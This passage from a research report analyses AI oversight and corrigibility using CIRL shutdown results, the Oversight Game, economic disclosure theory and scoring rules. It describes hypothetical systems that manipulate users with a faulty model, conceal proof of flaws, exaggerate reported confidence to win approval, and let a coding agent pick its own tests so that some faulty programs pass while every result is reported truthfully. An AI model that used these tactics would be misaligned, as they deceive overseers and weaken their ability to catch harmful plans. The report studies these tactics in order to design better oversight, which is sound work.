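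### What Proposition 18 assumes about the overseer

Carey and Everitt prove that CIRL produces a shutdown aligned system, one that stops whenever the overseer's observations make continuing worse than shutdown. Their Proposition 18 has four conditions:

1. By the time the system responds to the request, it knows the human's preferences.
2. The system can always bring about its own shutdown.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
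4. The system knows everything the human has observed.

The proof covers the case where a vigilant human would request shutdown. The system can predict that request because it knows the human's preferences and observations. Under the third condition, such a request is never mistaken, so the system can conclude that stopping is at least as good as continuing. It therefore stops without needing to receive the request.

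To meet the third condition while remaining vigilant, the overseer has to know which plans are sound. The uninformed overseer in case B stops every plan, including the sound half, and so requests shutdown when continuing would be better. The fourth condition doesn't provide this knowledge, since it covers what the system knows about the human's observations and not the reverse. Like the indifference methods, the theorem assumes that the overseer has the information and gives the system no separate reason to supply it.

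Without the third condition, a CIRL system in case B can earn 0.5 by running the sound plans against the overseer's instructions. Such a system is shutdown aligned but not obedient. Carey and Everitt suggest that CIRL could still lead to obedience through their Theorem 10, which covers systems that can't rule out that shutdown is better. But Proposition 18 requires the system to know the human's preferences, so the two results are hard to use together. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

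### A wrong model of the human

Carey and Everitt's Example 26 shows what can happen when a CIRL system misjudges how people respond to it. A user has one of three equally likely wishes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the system has a matching action for each. Action 0 is shutdown. Users state their wish accurately unless the system manipulates them, in which case they state the next number up, or 0 if their wish is 2. A system that knows this can reverse the shift and still do what each user wants.

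Suppose, however, that manipulation actually moves the statement up by two. The system corrects for the wrong shift and always takes the wrong action. Payoffs of 0 for shutdown, +1 for any other action that matches the user's wish and −1 for one that doesn't reproduce the averages that Carey and Everitt give:

| User's wish | No manipulation, system obeys | Manipulation, correct model | Manipulation, wrong model |
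|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shut down) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

(Carey and Everitt's text describes the second kind of user as accurate even under manipulation. The policy they give for that user makes sense only if the statement moves up by two, and their figure's caption also says that manipulation changes the request.)

Carey and Everitt call manipulation the unique best policy, but with these payoffs it gains nothing even when the system's model is correct. For their claim to hold, manipulation must also bring the user some extra benefit. If that benefit is 0.1, manipulation is the better policy only when the system is more than 92.5% sure of its model. A system with suitable doubts about how people react would not manipulate them, so the danger comes from a system that is confident in a wrong model.

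A system that obeys and doesn't manipulate earns 2/3 under either model, because obeying doesn't require knowing how manipulation would distort what users say. An instruction cannot correct the manipulating system, because it decodes every instruction with the same faulty model. If a user notices the problem and tells it again to stop, the system misreads that instruction too.

### The Oversight Game

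The models so far address whether a system would wait for a decision. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) consider a long job in which constant supervision would be impractical. They leave an existing agent unchanged and add a layer that decides, at each step, whether to act on the agent's proposal or ask for oversight. The overseer simultaneously decides whether to trust the system or oversee it.

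| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| System asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Overseer can replace the action or shut the system down |

The overseer can intervene only if the system asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the incentives that lead a system to defer, but it makes safety depend entirely on the system asking at the right time.

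Their main guarantee applies to Markov potential games. In these games, each side's expected total reward has two parts. One is a potential, Φ, which both sides share, and the other is a term that the side's own policy can't affect. Write a for the system's extra term and b for the overseer's:

- system's value = Φ + a, where a depends only on the overseer's policy
- overseer's value = Φ + b, where b depends only on the system's policy

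Suppose the system switches from asking to acting in one situation and is no worse off. Its policy can't change *a*, so Φ can't have fallen. Overman and Bayati also assume that *b* doesn't fall when the system stops asking, which they call the "ask-burden" assumption. The overseer's value therefore can't have fallen either, so under these conditions the human doesn't lose when the system gains by taking more autonomy.

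The assumption rules out overseers who benefit from questions in ways that Φ omits. These might include overseers who stay alert or in practice by answering questions.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce the small penalties by changing only its own policy without making the pair unsafe. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, but doesn't need to know the original agent's reward.

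If the human's and the system's rewards differ slightly, a weaker guarantee holds. When each departs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch to acting that benefits the system can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. This limit can be very loose. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it is 200.

### Tests in a gridworld and with language models

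Overman and Bayati first tested the idea in a gridworld of 10 by 12 squares. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then put lava in three places on its route. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so when it intervened it picked a safe move at random.

The system and the overseer learned separately from the shared reward. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while both reduced their interventions from about half of all steps to 28%. In a second version, only the system was penalized for asking (0.05), and only the overseer was penalized for overseeing (0.5). The system then asked at about 40% of steps and the overseer oversaw about 32%, still with no unsafe moves. The theoretical guarantee only limits the loss to 200, four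 times the lava penalty, so it does little to explain this result.

A more realistic test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give everyone invited to a party access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but doesn't say when the access should end. The assistant might also misread the guest list. The expected reward is −32 if the assistant always acts alone, about −18 if it asks at every step, and about +21 if it asks only about the guest list and the end time.

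Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the system and the overseer. They were trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30. Over ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. By the end, the system asked at about 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones, and the overseer intervened at nearly 100% and 3%.

Much of the improvement came from the system asking fewer needless questions. The system already had instructions to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky. Early in training, it asked at about 85% of risky steps, but also at 40–50% of safe steps, where each question carried a penalty of 3.

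The experiments show that two learners can coordinate on when to use oversight, but they don't test whether a system would share private information. Both models read the same description of each situation, and the simulation always prevented the harm when the system asked and the overseer intervened at a risky step. A human overseer might instead receive a question that leaves out the reason for asking.

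Another limit is that both sides choose at once, so the overseer has to decide whether to oversee before learning whether the system has asked. In case B, suppose that asking and overseeing each lower the payoff by 0.1, and that overseeing a flawed plan stops it. An overseer who can't see the flaws has to oversee every plan, and the average payoff is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.35. If the question arrived first, the overseer could oversee only the flawed half, and the average would be 0.4. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

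## Disclosure rules that count silence against the system

A system that is rewarded whenever its plan runs benefits from approval even if the plan is flawed. The overseer can still learn from what such a system leaves out. If a sound plan would have been easy to prove sound, a system that offers no proof probably has a flawed plan.

Economists have studied this inference since the early 1980s, mainly for sellers who know more than their customers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two groups. In one, the informed side can withhold facts but can't lie, because others can verify whatever it discloses. In the other, known as cheap talk, nobody can verify anything. The original papers are about salesmen, company managers and prosecutors. They don't include the calculations for cases A and B below, which apply their results to an overseer.

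In these calculations, the system earns 1 if its plan runs and 0 if the overseer stops it. As before, a sound plan is worth +1 to the human, a flawed one −4 and a shutdown 0. The share of sound plans is also unchanged, at 90% in case A and 50% in case B.

### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks how much a seller will disclose if lying is impossible but silence is allowed. In his example, a seller offers boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples each box holds, and buyers can check any statement for free after the sale. The seller may state the exact number, say nothing, or say something vague but true, such as that a box holds at least three apples.

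Suppose buyers at first treat an unlabelled box as average and pay for 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by stating the number. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold about 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 now gain by labelling theirs, and so on until only the empty boxes have no label. Grossman's buyers anticipate this and assume that a box holds the smallest number consistent with the seller's statement. They need no experience with the seller, because they can work out that a seller with more apples would have said so.

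Economists call this result unravelling. To prove it, suppose two sellers whose goods differ in quality made the same statement. Buyers couldn't tell them apart, so they would pay a price between the two values. The seller with the better goods would then have earned more by stating the exact quality, so that seller wouldn't have made the shared statement.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a similar "persuasion game". A salesman has several facts about a product and may report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. His commission rises with the quantity he sells. In one equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. In another, the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rules out this second equilibrium because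 a buyer acting in their own interest would not ignore a precise, verifiable fact.

In case B, an overseer who receives no evidence stops the plan, since only half of all plans are sound. A system with a sound plan therefore shows its evidence and earns 1 instead of 0. The plans without evidence are then all flawed, and the overseer stops them. The human averages 0.5, as much as with full information, even though the system gains nothing from the human's welfare.

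Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that require disclosure. Where unravelling works, a disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying. The same is true in case B. If the system can't lie and the overseer can check its evidence without effort, the ban on deception in the 2015 list of requirements for corrigibility is enough without a separate duty to inform the overseer.

### Why the argument stalls in case A

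In case A, an overseer who receives no evidence is right to let the plan run, so a system with a sound plan gains nothing by showing its evidence. If every system stays silent, the overseer again averages 0.5 instead of 0.9.

The apple seller has a reason to disclose because the price changes whenever buyers' beliefs do. Milgrom's proof likewise depends on a buyer who buys a little more whenever the expected quality rises. But an overseer chooses between only two requests, so raising their confidence from 90% to 100% gains the system nothing.

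Case A has a second stable outcome, in which the overseer stops every plan that arrives without evidence. Systems with sound plans then show their evidence, so only flawed plans arrive without any, and the overseer is right to stop those. An overseer can move from the first outcome to the second by announcing a rule of "no evidence, no approval" and keeping to it while the system adapts. If sound plans always come with evidence, the human's average rises to 0.9.

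The rule meets Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance, which allows the overseer to request shutdown more often than necessary. It also meets the stronger condition, based on the request a fully informed overseer would make, because no flawed plan runs.

### When the system may have no evidence

Unravelling requires the seller to have the evidence and the buyers to know that the seller has it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives two theories of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) restates a now-standard assumption from the 1985 paper, that the seller sometimes has no information and can't prove that it has none. A seller with bad news can therefore pass for one who knows nothing.

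For example, suppose only half of the apple sellers have counted their apples, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Buyers will value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples. Sellers who know they have more will say so, and those who know they have fewer will stay silent. About 71% of the unlabelled boxes come from sellers who haven't counted, and these hold 50 apples on average. The other 29% come from sellers who are hiding a low number, and these hold about 21.

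*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example that is closer to the overseer's problem because a product's quality can only be high or low. The seller tests the product, but the test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller reports high quality but stays silent about low quality, so the buyer can't tell whether silence means that the quality is low or that the test was inconclusive.

Let e be the chance that a system with a sound plan can prove it. Under the rule, the overseer in case A approves only the sound plans that come with proof, so the human averages 0.9e. The human would average 0.5 if the overseer approved every plan, so the rule helps only if e is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. In case B, the overseer would stop plans without proof anyway, so the rule changes nothing and the human averages 0.5e.

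If a share s of plans is sound, approving everything yields 5s − 4 and the rule yields se, so the rule is better when e is greater than 5 − 4/s:

| Share of plans that are sound | Average if silence is approved | Average under the rule | Chance of evidence needed for the rule to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.25 | 0.85e | 29% |
| 90% (case A) | 0.5 | 0.9e | 56% |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.95e | 79% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.99e | 96% |

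For a system whose plans are nearly always good, the rule pays only if nearly every sound plan comes with proof.

This comparison treats e as fixed, but the rule rewards the system for raising it, either by running tests it would otherwise skip or by choosing plans that are easy to prove sound. If e starts at 0.5, the rule yields an average of 0.45, slightly less than approving everything. If the system then proves 80% of its sound plans, the average rises to 0.72.

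An overseer who has another source of information can apply the rule more selectively. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes managers who stay silent until investors hear bad news from elsewhere, then disclose what they know because it is less bad than investors fear. An independent check on an AI system could have a similar effect. Suppose the overseer in case A runs the check from earlier, which flags 80% of flawed plans and 5% of sound ones, and demands evidence only for flagged plans. Only 36% of flagged plans are sound, so the overseer will stop any that come without evidence, and the system has a reason to prove the sound ones. The human averages 0.775 + 0.045e. If e is 0.8, that is 0.811, compared with 0.72 if the overseer demands evidence for every plan. Demanding evidence for every plan is better only if e is above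 about 0.91.

Another option is to let silent plans run but punish the system if evidence of a hidden flaw later emerges. In Dye's 2015 model, an investigator has probability q of catching a seller who withheld information, and a caught seller pays the buyers β times the amount they overpaid. If the seller keeps the original price and qβ is less than 1, the seller still gains from silence whenever they would have gained without a penalty. For a wide range of values, a larger penalty even reduces disclosure, because buyers expect compensation and so pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing.

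Lowering an AI system's reward doesn't compensate the overseer, so this last effect wouldn't arise. But small penalties would still fail. In case A, the system gets a reward of 1 for hiding a flaw and 0 for disclosing it. If the overseer later discovers one hidden flaw in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 for disclosure to have the higher expected reward.

### Claims that nobody can verify

If the overseer can't verify what the system says, a system that always gains by running can't tell them anything useful about whether to stop it. If one message led to approval and another to a stop, the system would send the first for every plan, so the message would carry no information. The overseer would then approve everything in case A and stop everything in case B, as if the system had said nothing.

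Unverifiable messages can be informative when the two sides' interests partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that the better-informed side then in effect discloses only which of several ranges the truth lies in. They also show that, under further assumptions, the messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof of one of the 1982 paper's theorems and supplied a correct version.

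Suppose a system asks for computing time for a job that needs between 0 and 100 hours, with every amount equally likely. The overseer wants to grant exactly what the job needs, but the system does best with 10 hours more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the hours granted and the hours it prefers. If the overseer believed the system's exact figures, the system would add 10 hours to every request.

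The most informative arrangement has two messages, one for jobs that need up to 30 hours and one for jobs that need more. The overseer grants the average for the reported range, which is 15 or 65 hours. A system whose job needs exactly 30 hours would prefer 40, which is 25 hours from either grant, so it gains nothing by switching messages. For any other job, the system does better by sending the true message. Up to five ranges are possible if the system wants only 2 extra hours, but its messages carry no information if it wants 25 or more.

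Grossman offers another remedy for claims that are too hard to verify. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality, so even a seller without competitors offers full cover. In cases A and B, full cover would mean paying the human 5 whenever a plan turned out to be flawed, to make up the difference between −4 and +1. A developer could make that payment. Reducing the system's reward after a failure might discourage it from running flawed plans, but would still leave the human with the loss.

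### Persuasion by choosing what to test

A system might also influence the overseer by choosing what evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation but must report its full result. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% with a perfect one.

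The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of all defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and knows exactly how the investigation works. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

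A system in case B can do the same with its recommendations. Suppose it recommends every sound plan and a quarter of the flawed ones, and the overseer knows this. Of the recommended plans, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 80% are sound, which is the break-even point. If the overseer approves them, the system runs 62.5% of its plans, compared with 50% if it discloses every flaw. The overseer's average payoff is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.125 × 4 = 0.

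This policy still satisfies Carey and Everitt's definition, because vigilance requires a stop only when continuing is strictly worse than shutdown, and here the two are equal. If the system also obeys stop requests and shutting it down leaves the human at 0, it is shutdown instructable. Their Proposition 6 guarantees the human an average of at least 0. The average under this system is exactly 0, so the guarantee can't be higher without a further condition. The policy fails the stronger condition, because a fully informed overseer would stop one in five of the plans that run.

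Every plan the system advises against is flawed, so an overseer who audited only its warnings would find them all accurate. The overseer would have to check the recommended plans to discover the problem.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the informed side can commit to its investigation in advance. A trained system may roughly fit this assumption if its behaviour is stable and the overseer knows its record. A coding agent that writes its own tests fits it even better. It could choose tests that every sound program and a quarter of the faulty ones pass, then report all the results truthfully. The overseer would need to choose the tests or have someone else choose them, because requiring the agent to report every result would not help.

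The overseer can also set a standard above the break-even point. If they commit to approving recommendations only when at least 95% of recommended plans are sound, the system can recommend only one flawed plan for every 19 sound ones:

| What happens in case B | Plans that run | Of these, flawed | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system offers no evidence | 0% | – | 0 |
| The system discloses every flaw | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
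| The overseer approves at 80% sound | 62.5% | 20% | 0 |
| The overseer approves only at 95% sound | 52.6% | 5% | 0.39 |

The stricter standard is hard to maintain because a recommendation that is 90% reliable falls short of it but is still worth approving when the overseer has to decide. In case A, the system doesn't need to persuade the overseer, who already approves every plan without any evidence.

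### What a system could prove

Disclosure rules work only if the system has something verifiable to disclose. Grossman contrasts a statement that a box holds ten oranges, which anyone can check, with a claim that a product will make the buyer happy. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers can't be verified either, because "best" is too vague. For an AI system, checkable evidence might include test results from a computer it doesn't control, a record of its commands kept by outside software, or a machine-checkable proof. A bare assurance that a code change is safe is more like the doctor's claim.

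Even good evidence may concern the wrong fact. The coding agent that uploaded its changes to the wrong place had passed 225 tests, none of which checked the destination. Evidence proves that a plan is sound only if it covers every serious way the plan could fail.

Proving a plan flawed is often easier than proving it sound. In the bug-finding task that Bottman and Oblomkov used, a single failing input proves that a program is faulty, but a single success doesn't prove it correct. A system that gains when its plan runs therefore has to prove the plan sound, which is harder, and gains by hiding proof of any flaws. For open-ended work, e may be well below the level the rule needs. Restricting what a plan can do may raise e. For example, if the operating system confines a plan to one folder, the overseer can check that restriction and know that the plan won't delete files elsewhere, without understanding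 the rest of the plan.

Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can verify that the salesman has reported everything he knows. Outside software can do something similar for an agent by logging its actions. If the log lists ten tests and the agent reports that eight passed, the overseer can assume that the other two failed. But a log of actions doesn't show what the system noticed and never acted on. Milgrom suggests modelling concealment by treating the number of facts the salesman has as uncertain, and the overseer then can't tell whether silence means bad news or no news.

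Milgrom also proves that if the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. An overseer with little time to read evidence has the same problem. A rival system might supply the unfavourable facts, but *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding informants can leave the person they inform worse off.

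### Keeping to the rule under pressure

To maintain the rule, the overseer has to refuse some plans that are probably sound. Suppose e is 0.8 in case A and systems show their evidence whenever they have it. Of the plans that arrive without evidence, 64% are sound, but running one loses 0.79 on average, so the overseer has good reason to refuse even without a prior commitment. If e is 0.5 instead, 82% of these plans are sound and running one gains 0.09 on average. An overseer who refuses them to encourage better evidence gives up that average gain each time. The threshold is again e = 5/9, above which running these plans loses value on average and below which it gains.

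The overseer's incentives may also differ from the human's interests. Suppose their manager blames them for delays but rarely for failures, so that refusing a plan feels as bad to them as a loss of 1. At e = 0.8, they will approve plans that come without evidence, since the expected loss of 0.79 is less than 1. If they always do this, systems have no reason to keep producing evidence. Once the systems stop, 90% of plans without evidence are sound, and approving them is correct even by the human's payoffs. The overseer may then keep approving them after the pressure has passed.

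Occasional exceptions do much less damage. If the overseer approves a quarter of the plans submitted without evidence at e = 0.8, the human's average falls from 0.72 to 0.665. A system with evidence still earns 1 by showing it and only 0.25 on average by withholding it. If producing the evidence reduces its reward by 0.05, the system will keep showing it until the overseer approves more than 95% of plans submitted without evidence.

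Software can reduce some of the pressure on the overseer by applying the rule automatically. For example, a code repository can block any change that hasn't passed its tests. People will still want to override the block when a deadline is close, so the protection depends on who has permission to do that.

Automatic refusal is also risky when stopping does harm. Suppose a stop in case A leaves the human with −2 instead of 0, perhaps because customers depend on the service. At e = 0.8, the rule then yields 0.72 − 0.28 × 2 = 0.16, compared with 0.5 for approving everything. The rule would do better than approving everything only if e exceeded about 93%.

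## Scoring reports by outcomes and by a rival system's challenges

A system that has good grounds for thinking a plan is sound, but can't prove it, can still state the probability that it is. Once the plan has run, the overseer can compare that probability with the result and reward the system for accuracy, even if nobody could have checked its reasoning beforehand. But a plan that the overseer stops produces no result, and if a plan does serious damage, the result comes too late to prevent it. The overseer could also reward a rival system for pointing out omissions in the report before the overseer decides whether to allow the plan.

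### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a reward. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement scores lower on average. A standard example is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. In its simplest form, it is 1 minus the squared error:

score = 1 − (r − y)²

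Here r is the reported probability that the plan is sound, and y is 1 if the plan turns out to be sound and 0 if it turns out to be flawed.

Suppose a system believes that a plan has a 70% chance of being sound. Its average score is 0.79 if it reports 0.7, 0.78 if it reports 0.8 and 0.70 if it reports 1. An exaggeration lowers the average by the square of its size, so a small exaggeration lowers it only slightly and a large one much more.

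This works if the plan runs regardless of what the system reports. But an overseer wants the report so they can decide whether to run the plan.

### A stopped plan leaves no outcome to score

With the payoffs of cases A and B, the overseer should approve a plan when the chance that it is sound is at least 0.8. Suppose the overseer approves a plan whenever the system reports a chance of at least 0.8, and stops it otherwise. The system gets the Brier score if the plan runs and a fixed score, k, if the overseer stops it. The calculations for this example are original to this report.

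A system that believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 scores k. If it reports 0.8 instead, the plan runs and its average score is 0.78, so it gains by exaggerating whenever k is below 0.78. More generally, a system that believes the probability is p and reports 0.8 averages 0.36 + 0.6p. If k were 0, even a system that knew its plan was flawed would gain by reporting 0.8.

Too large a payment causes the opposite problem:

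| System's belief | Average score if the plan runs | k = 0.70 | k = 0.84 | k = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.66 | Honest, stopped | Honest, stopped | Honest, stopped |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | Exaggerates, runs | Honest, stopped | Honest, stopped |
| 0.79 | 0.83 | Exaggerates, runs | Honest, stopped | Honest, stopped |
| 0.85 | 0.87 | Honest, runs | Honest, runs | Understates, stopped |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Honest, runs | Honest, runs | Honest, runs |

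Only k = 0.84 makes honest reporting optimal at every belief, because a system at the 0.8 threshold earns 0.84 by running its plan. For a threshold t, k must be 1 − t(1 − t), so the designer has to know the overseer's threshold. If the overseer raises the threshold to 0.9 and the designer keeps k at 0.84, every system with a belief between 0.8125 and 0.9 gains by reporting 0.9.

No flat payment for stopped plans keeps every system honest when the threshold is below one half. Suppose a sound plan is worth 4 and a flawed one −1, so that the threshold is 0.2. The payment must be at least 0.84 to keep systems with beliefs just below the threshold honest. But a system that believes its plan has a 0.5 chance of being sound averages only 0.75 when the plan runs, so it would understate its belief to get the plan stopped.

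The reward also weakens the incentive to make good plans. A system that submits only hopeless plans, and reports that they are hopeless, gets 0.84 for each, while a perfect plan gets at most 1.

### When approval is itself a reward

In cases A and B, the system also earns 1 whenever its plan runs. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash show that an ordinary proper scoring rule fails even without such a stake, because the overseer takes only one action and sees only its result. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) covers an expert with a direct interest in the decision and gives scoring rules that still make honesty optimal. In the example above, the flat payment would have to rise from 0.84 to 1.84. Utility indifference similarly compensates the system for being stopped.

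Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an overseer who controls only the approval rule and can't change the score or pay compensation. They assume that the system receives a score whether or not the overseer approves, which avoids the problem of stopped plans. They prove that any approval rule that perfectly separates good plans from bad ones makes some systems exaggerate. But the overseer can predict the exaggeration and raise the approval threshold to allow for it.

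Suppose approval is worth 0.01 on the scale of the Brier score. If the overseer sets the approval threshold at 0.8, every system with a belief between 0.7 and 0.8 gains by reporting 0.8. If the overseer sets it at 0.9, a system that believes 0.8 loses exactly 0.01 in accuracy by reporting 0.9, so systems with beliefs of 0.8 or higher report at least 0.9 and the others don't. The overseer then approves the right plans, but every system with a belief between 0.8 and 0.9 reports 0.9. Anyone else who took those reports at face value would be too confident.

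Since no report can exceed 1, this remedy works only if approval is worth at most 0.2² = 0.04. If the system earns 1 for running its plan, the designer would have to multiply the accuracy score by at least 25 for it to work.

### Paying for the value of the decision

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result to a decision-maker who always follows the recommendation. If the prediction is scored with the Brier rule, the expert has a reason to recommend actions whose results are easy to predict. For example, the expert can get a perfect score by recommending a plan that is certain to fail and predicting that it will fail, but would expect a lower score for recommending the best plan if its result is uncertain.

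Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can reward an honest recommendation, but that it can strictly reward honesty about the action's results only for their expected utility, not for their variance or the chance of a particular accident. For example, a plan from case A with a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −4 has the same expected value as a plan certain to yield 0.5, so no proper rule gives the system a strict reason to tell the overseer which kind it has.

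They also show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. In the simplest version, the system receives a fixed fraction of whatever the human gets. A plan that is sound with probability p is worth 5p − 4 to the human, so the system gains by recommending it only when p is above 0.8. If the overseer stops the plan, both get 0, and the designer doesn't need to calculate a flat payment.

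Selling shares at a rising price also reveals the expected value. Suppose a system that reports a value of m receives m shares and pays m²/2 for them. For the 90% plan, whose true value is 0.5, an honest system gets half a share. It pays 0.125 and expects 0.25 back, a gain of 0.125. If it reports 1 instead, it pays 0.5 for a full share and expects 0.5 back, for no gain.

The theorem also covers decision-makers with private information. The expert then gives a recommendation for each thing the decision-maker might know, and the decision-maker follows the one that applies. For the plan that deletes old backups, the system could recommend running it unless the overseer needs the backups. Someone still has to list in advance what might matter to an overseer.

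A system that holds shares has the overseer's goal, as in an assistance game, and needs no separate reward for accuracy. But the designer has to measure the human's utility for every outcome. If the measure is the overseer's impression of how things went, the system can gain by hiding damage, as it can under ordinary human feedback.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss a method by Chen, Kash and colleagues that avoids measuring utility. The decision-maker sometimes takes actions that look bad, and divides each score by the probability of taking that action. For example, an overseer could run one in twenty of the plans they would otherwise stop and multiply those scores by 20. Each report's expected score is then the same as if every plan ran, so honesty is optimal whatever the threshold. In case B, however, running one in twenty flawed plans lowers the human's average from 0.5 to 0.4, and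 few overseers would knowingly run a plan that might do serious harm.

It may be safer to score reports against a substitute for the real outcome, such as the result of running a stopped plan on an isolated copy of the computer. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists substitute outcomes among the proposed remedies. Substitutes help only as far as the test reproduces the conditions in which the plan would fail.

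### Forecasts that change what they predict

A report that causes a shutdown is an extreme case of a forecast that affects its own outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of inflation forecasts, which affect consumer behavior and therefore inflation. Strictly proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when events are easier to predict, so a forecaster that can influence events can raise its expected score by making them more predictable.

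A decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, but the forecaster can gain by influencing which action they choose. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm. Action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1 and the forecaster averages −0.69. If it claims action 1 has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes action 2, whose result is easier to predict, and the forecaster averages −0.56.

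Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that when there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can stop the forecaster from steering the decision towards a question that is easier to forecast. Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An easier question raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the decision towards it.

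Suppose one of two forecasters lies about action 1 while the other is honest, and the decision-maker acts on the more favourable forecast for each action. The decision-maker takes action 1, and the liar scores 0.22 less than its rival on average. Hudson proves that under this rule the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of forecasts in which no forecaster would gain by changing only its own. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones, in which one forecaster's gain is always another's loss, can guarantee this.

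Joint scoring also removes the need for the flat reward of 0.84. Suppose two systems both believe a plan has a 70% chance of being sound, and the overseer runs the plan if either reports at least 0.8. Both get 0 if the overseer stops the plan. A system that reports 0.8 against an honest rival averages −0.01, so it does better by reporting 0.7, and the designer doesn't have to know the threshold. But if both systems also get 1 whenever the plan runs, an average loss of 0.01 won't deter either from exaggerating.

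Hudson tested the method on small simulated decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained with ordinary scoring learned to steer the decision. They became better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting the others, and the user's results stopped improving early. With joint scoring, the models' accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Joint scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, which would not be the case for two systems with different information.

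### Rewarding a rival for what the first system left out

Forecasters in joint scoring compete over accuracy, but a rival can also compete by telling the overseer facts that the other system would rather hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when such competition brings out everything a decision-maker needs. They assume that the information is verifiable. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what an informant wants may not need a second informant, since silence already suggests bad news. Competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

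A critic, meaning a rival system that challenges plans, could help in case A, where most plans are sound and the overseer has no reason to treat silence as bad news. Suppose the critic finds and proves a share d of the flaws hidden by the planner, the system that submits plans. If the overseer approves every unchallenged plan, the human averages 0.5 + 0.4d. When the planner can prove 80% of its sound plans, the rule of "no evidence, no approval" yields 0.72, so approving unchallenged plans is better if the critic finds more than 55% of hidden flaws. In case B, the overseer should approve unchallenged plans only if the critic finds at least 75%.

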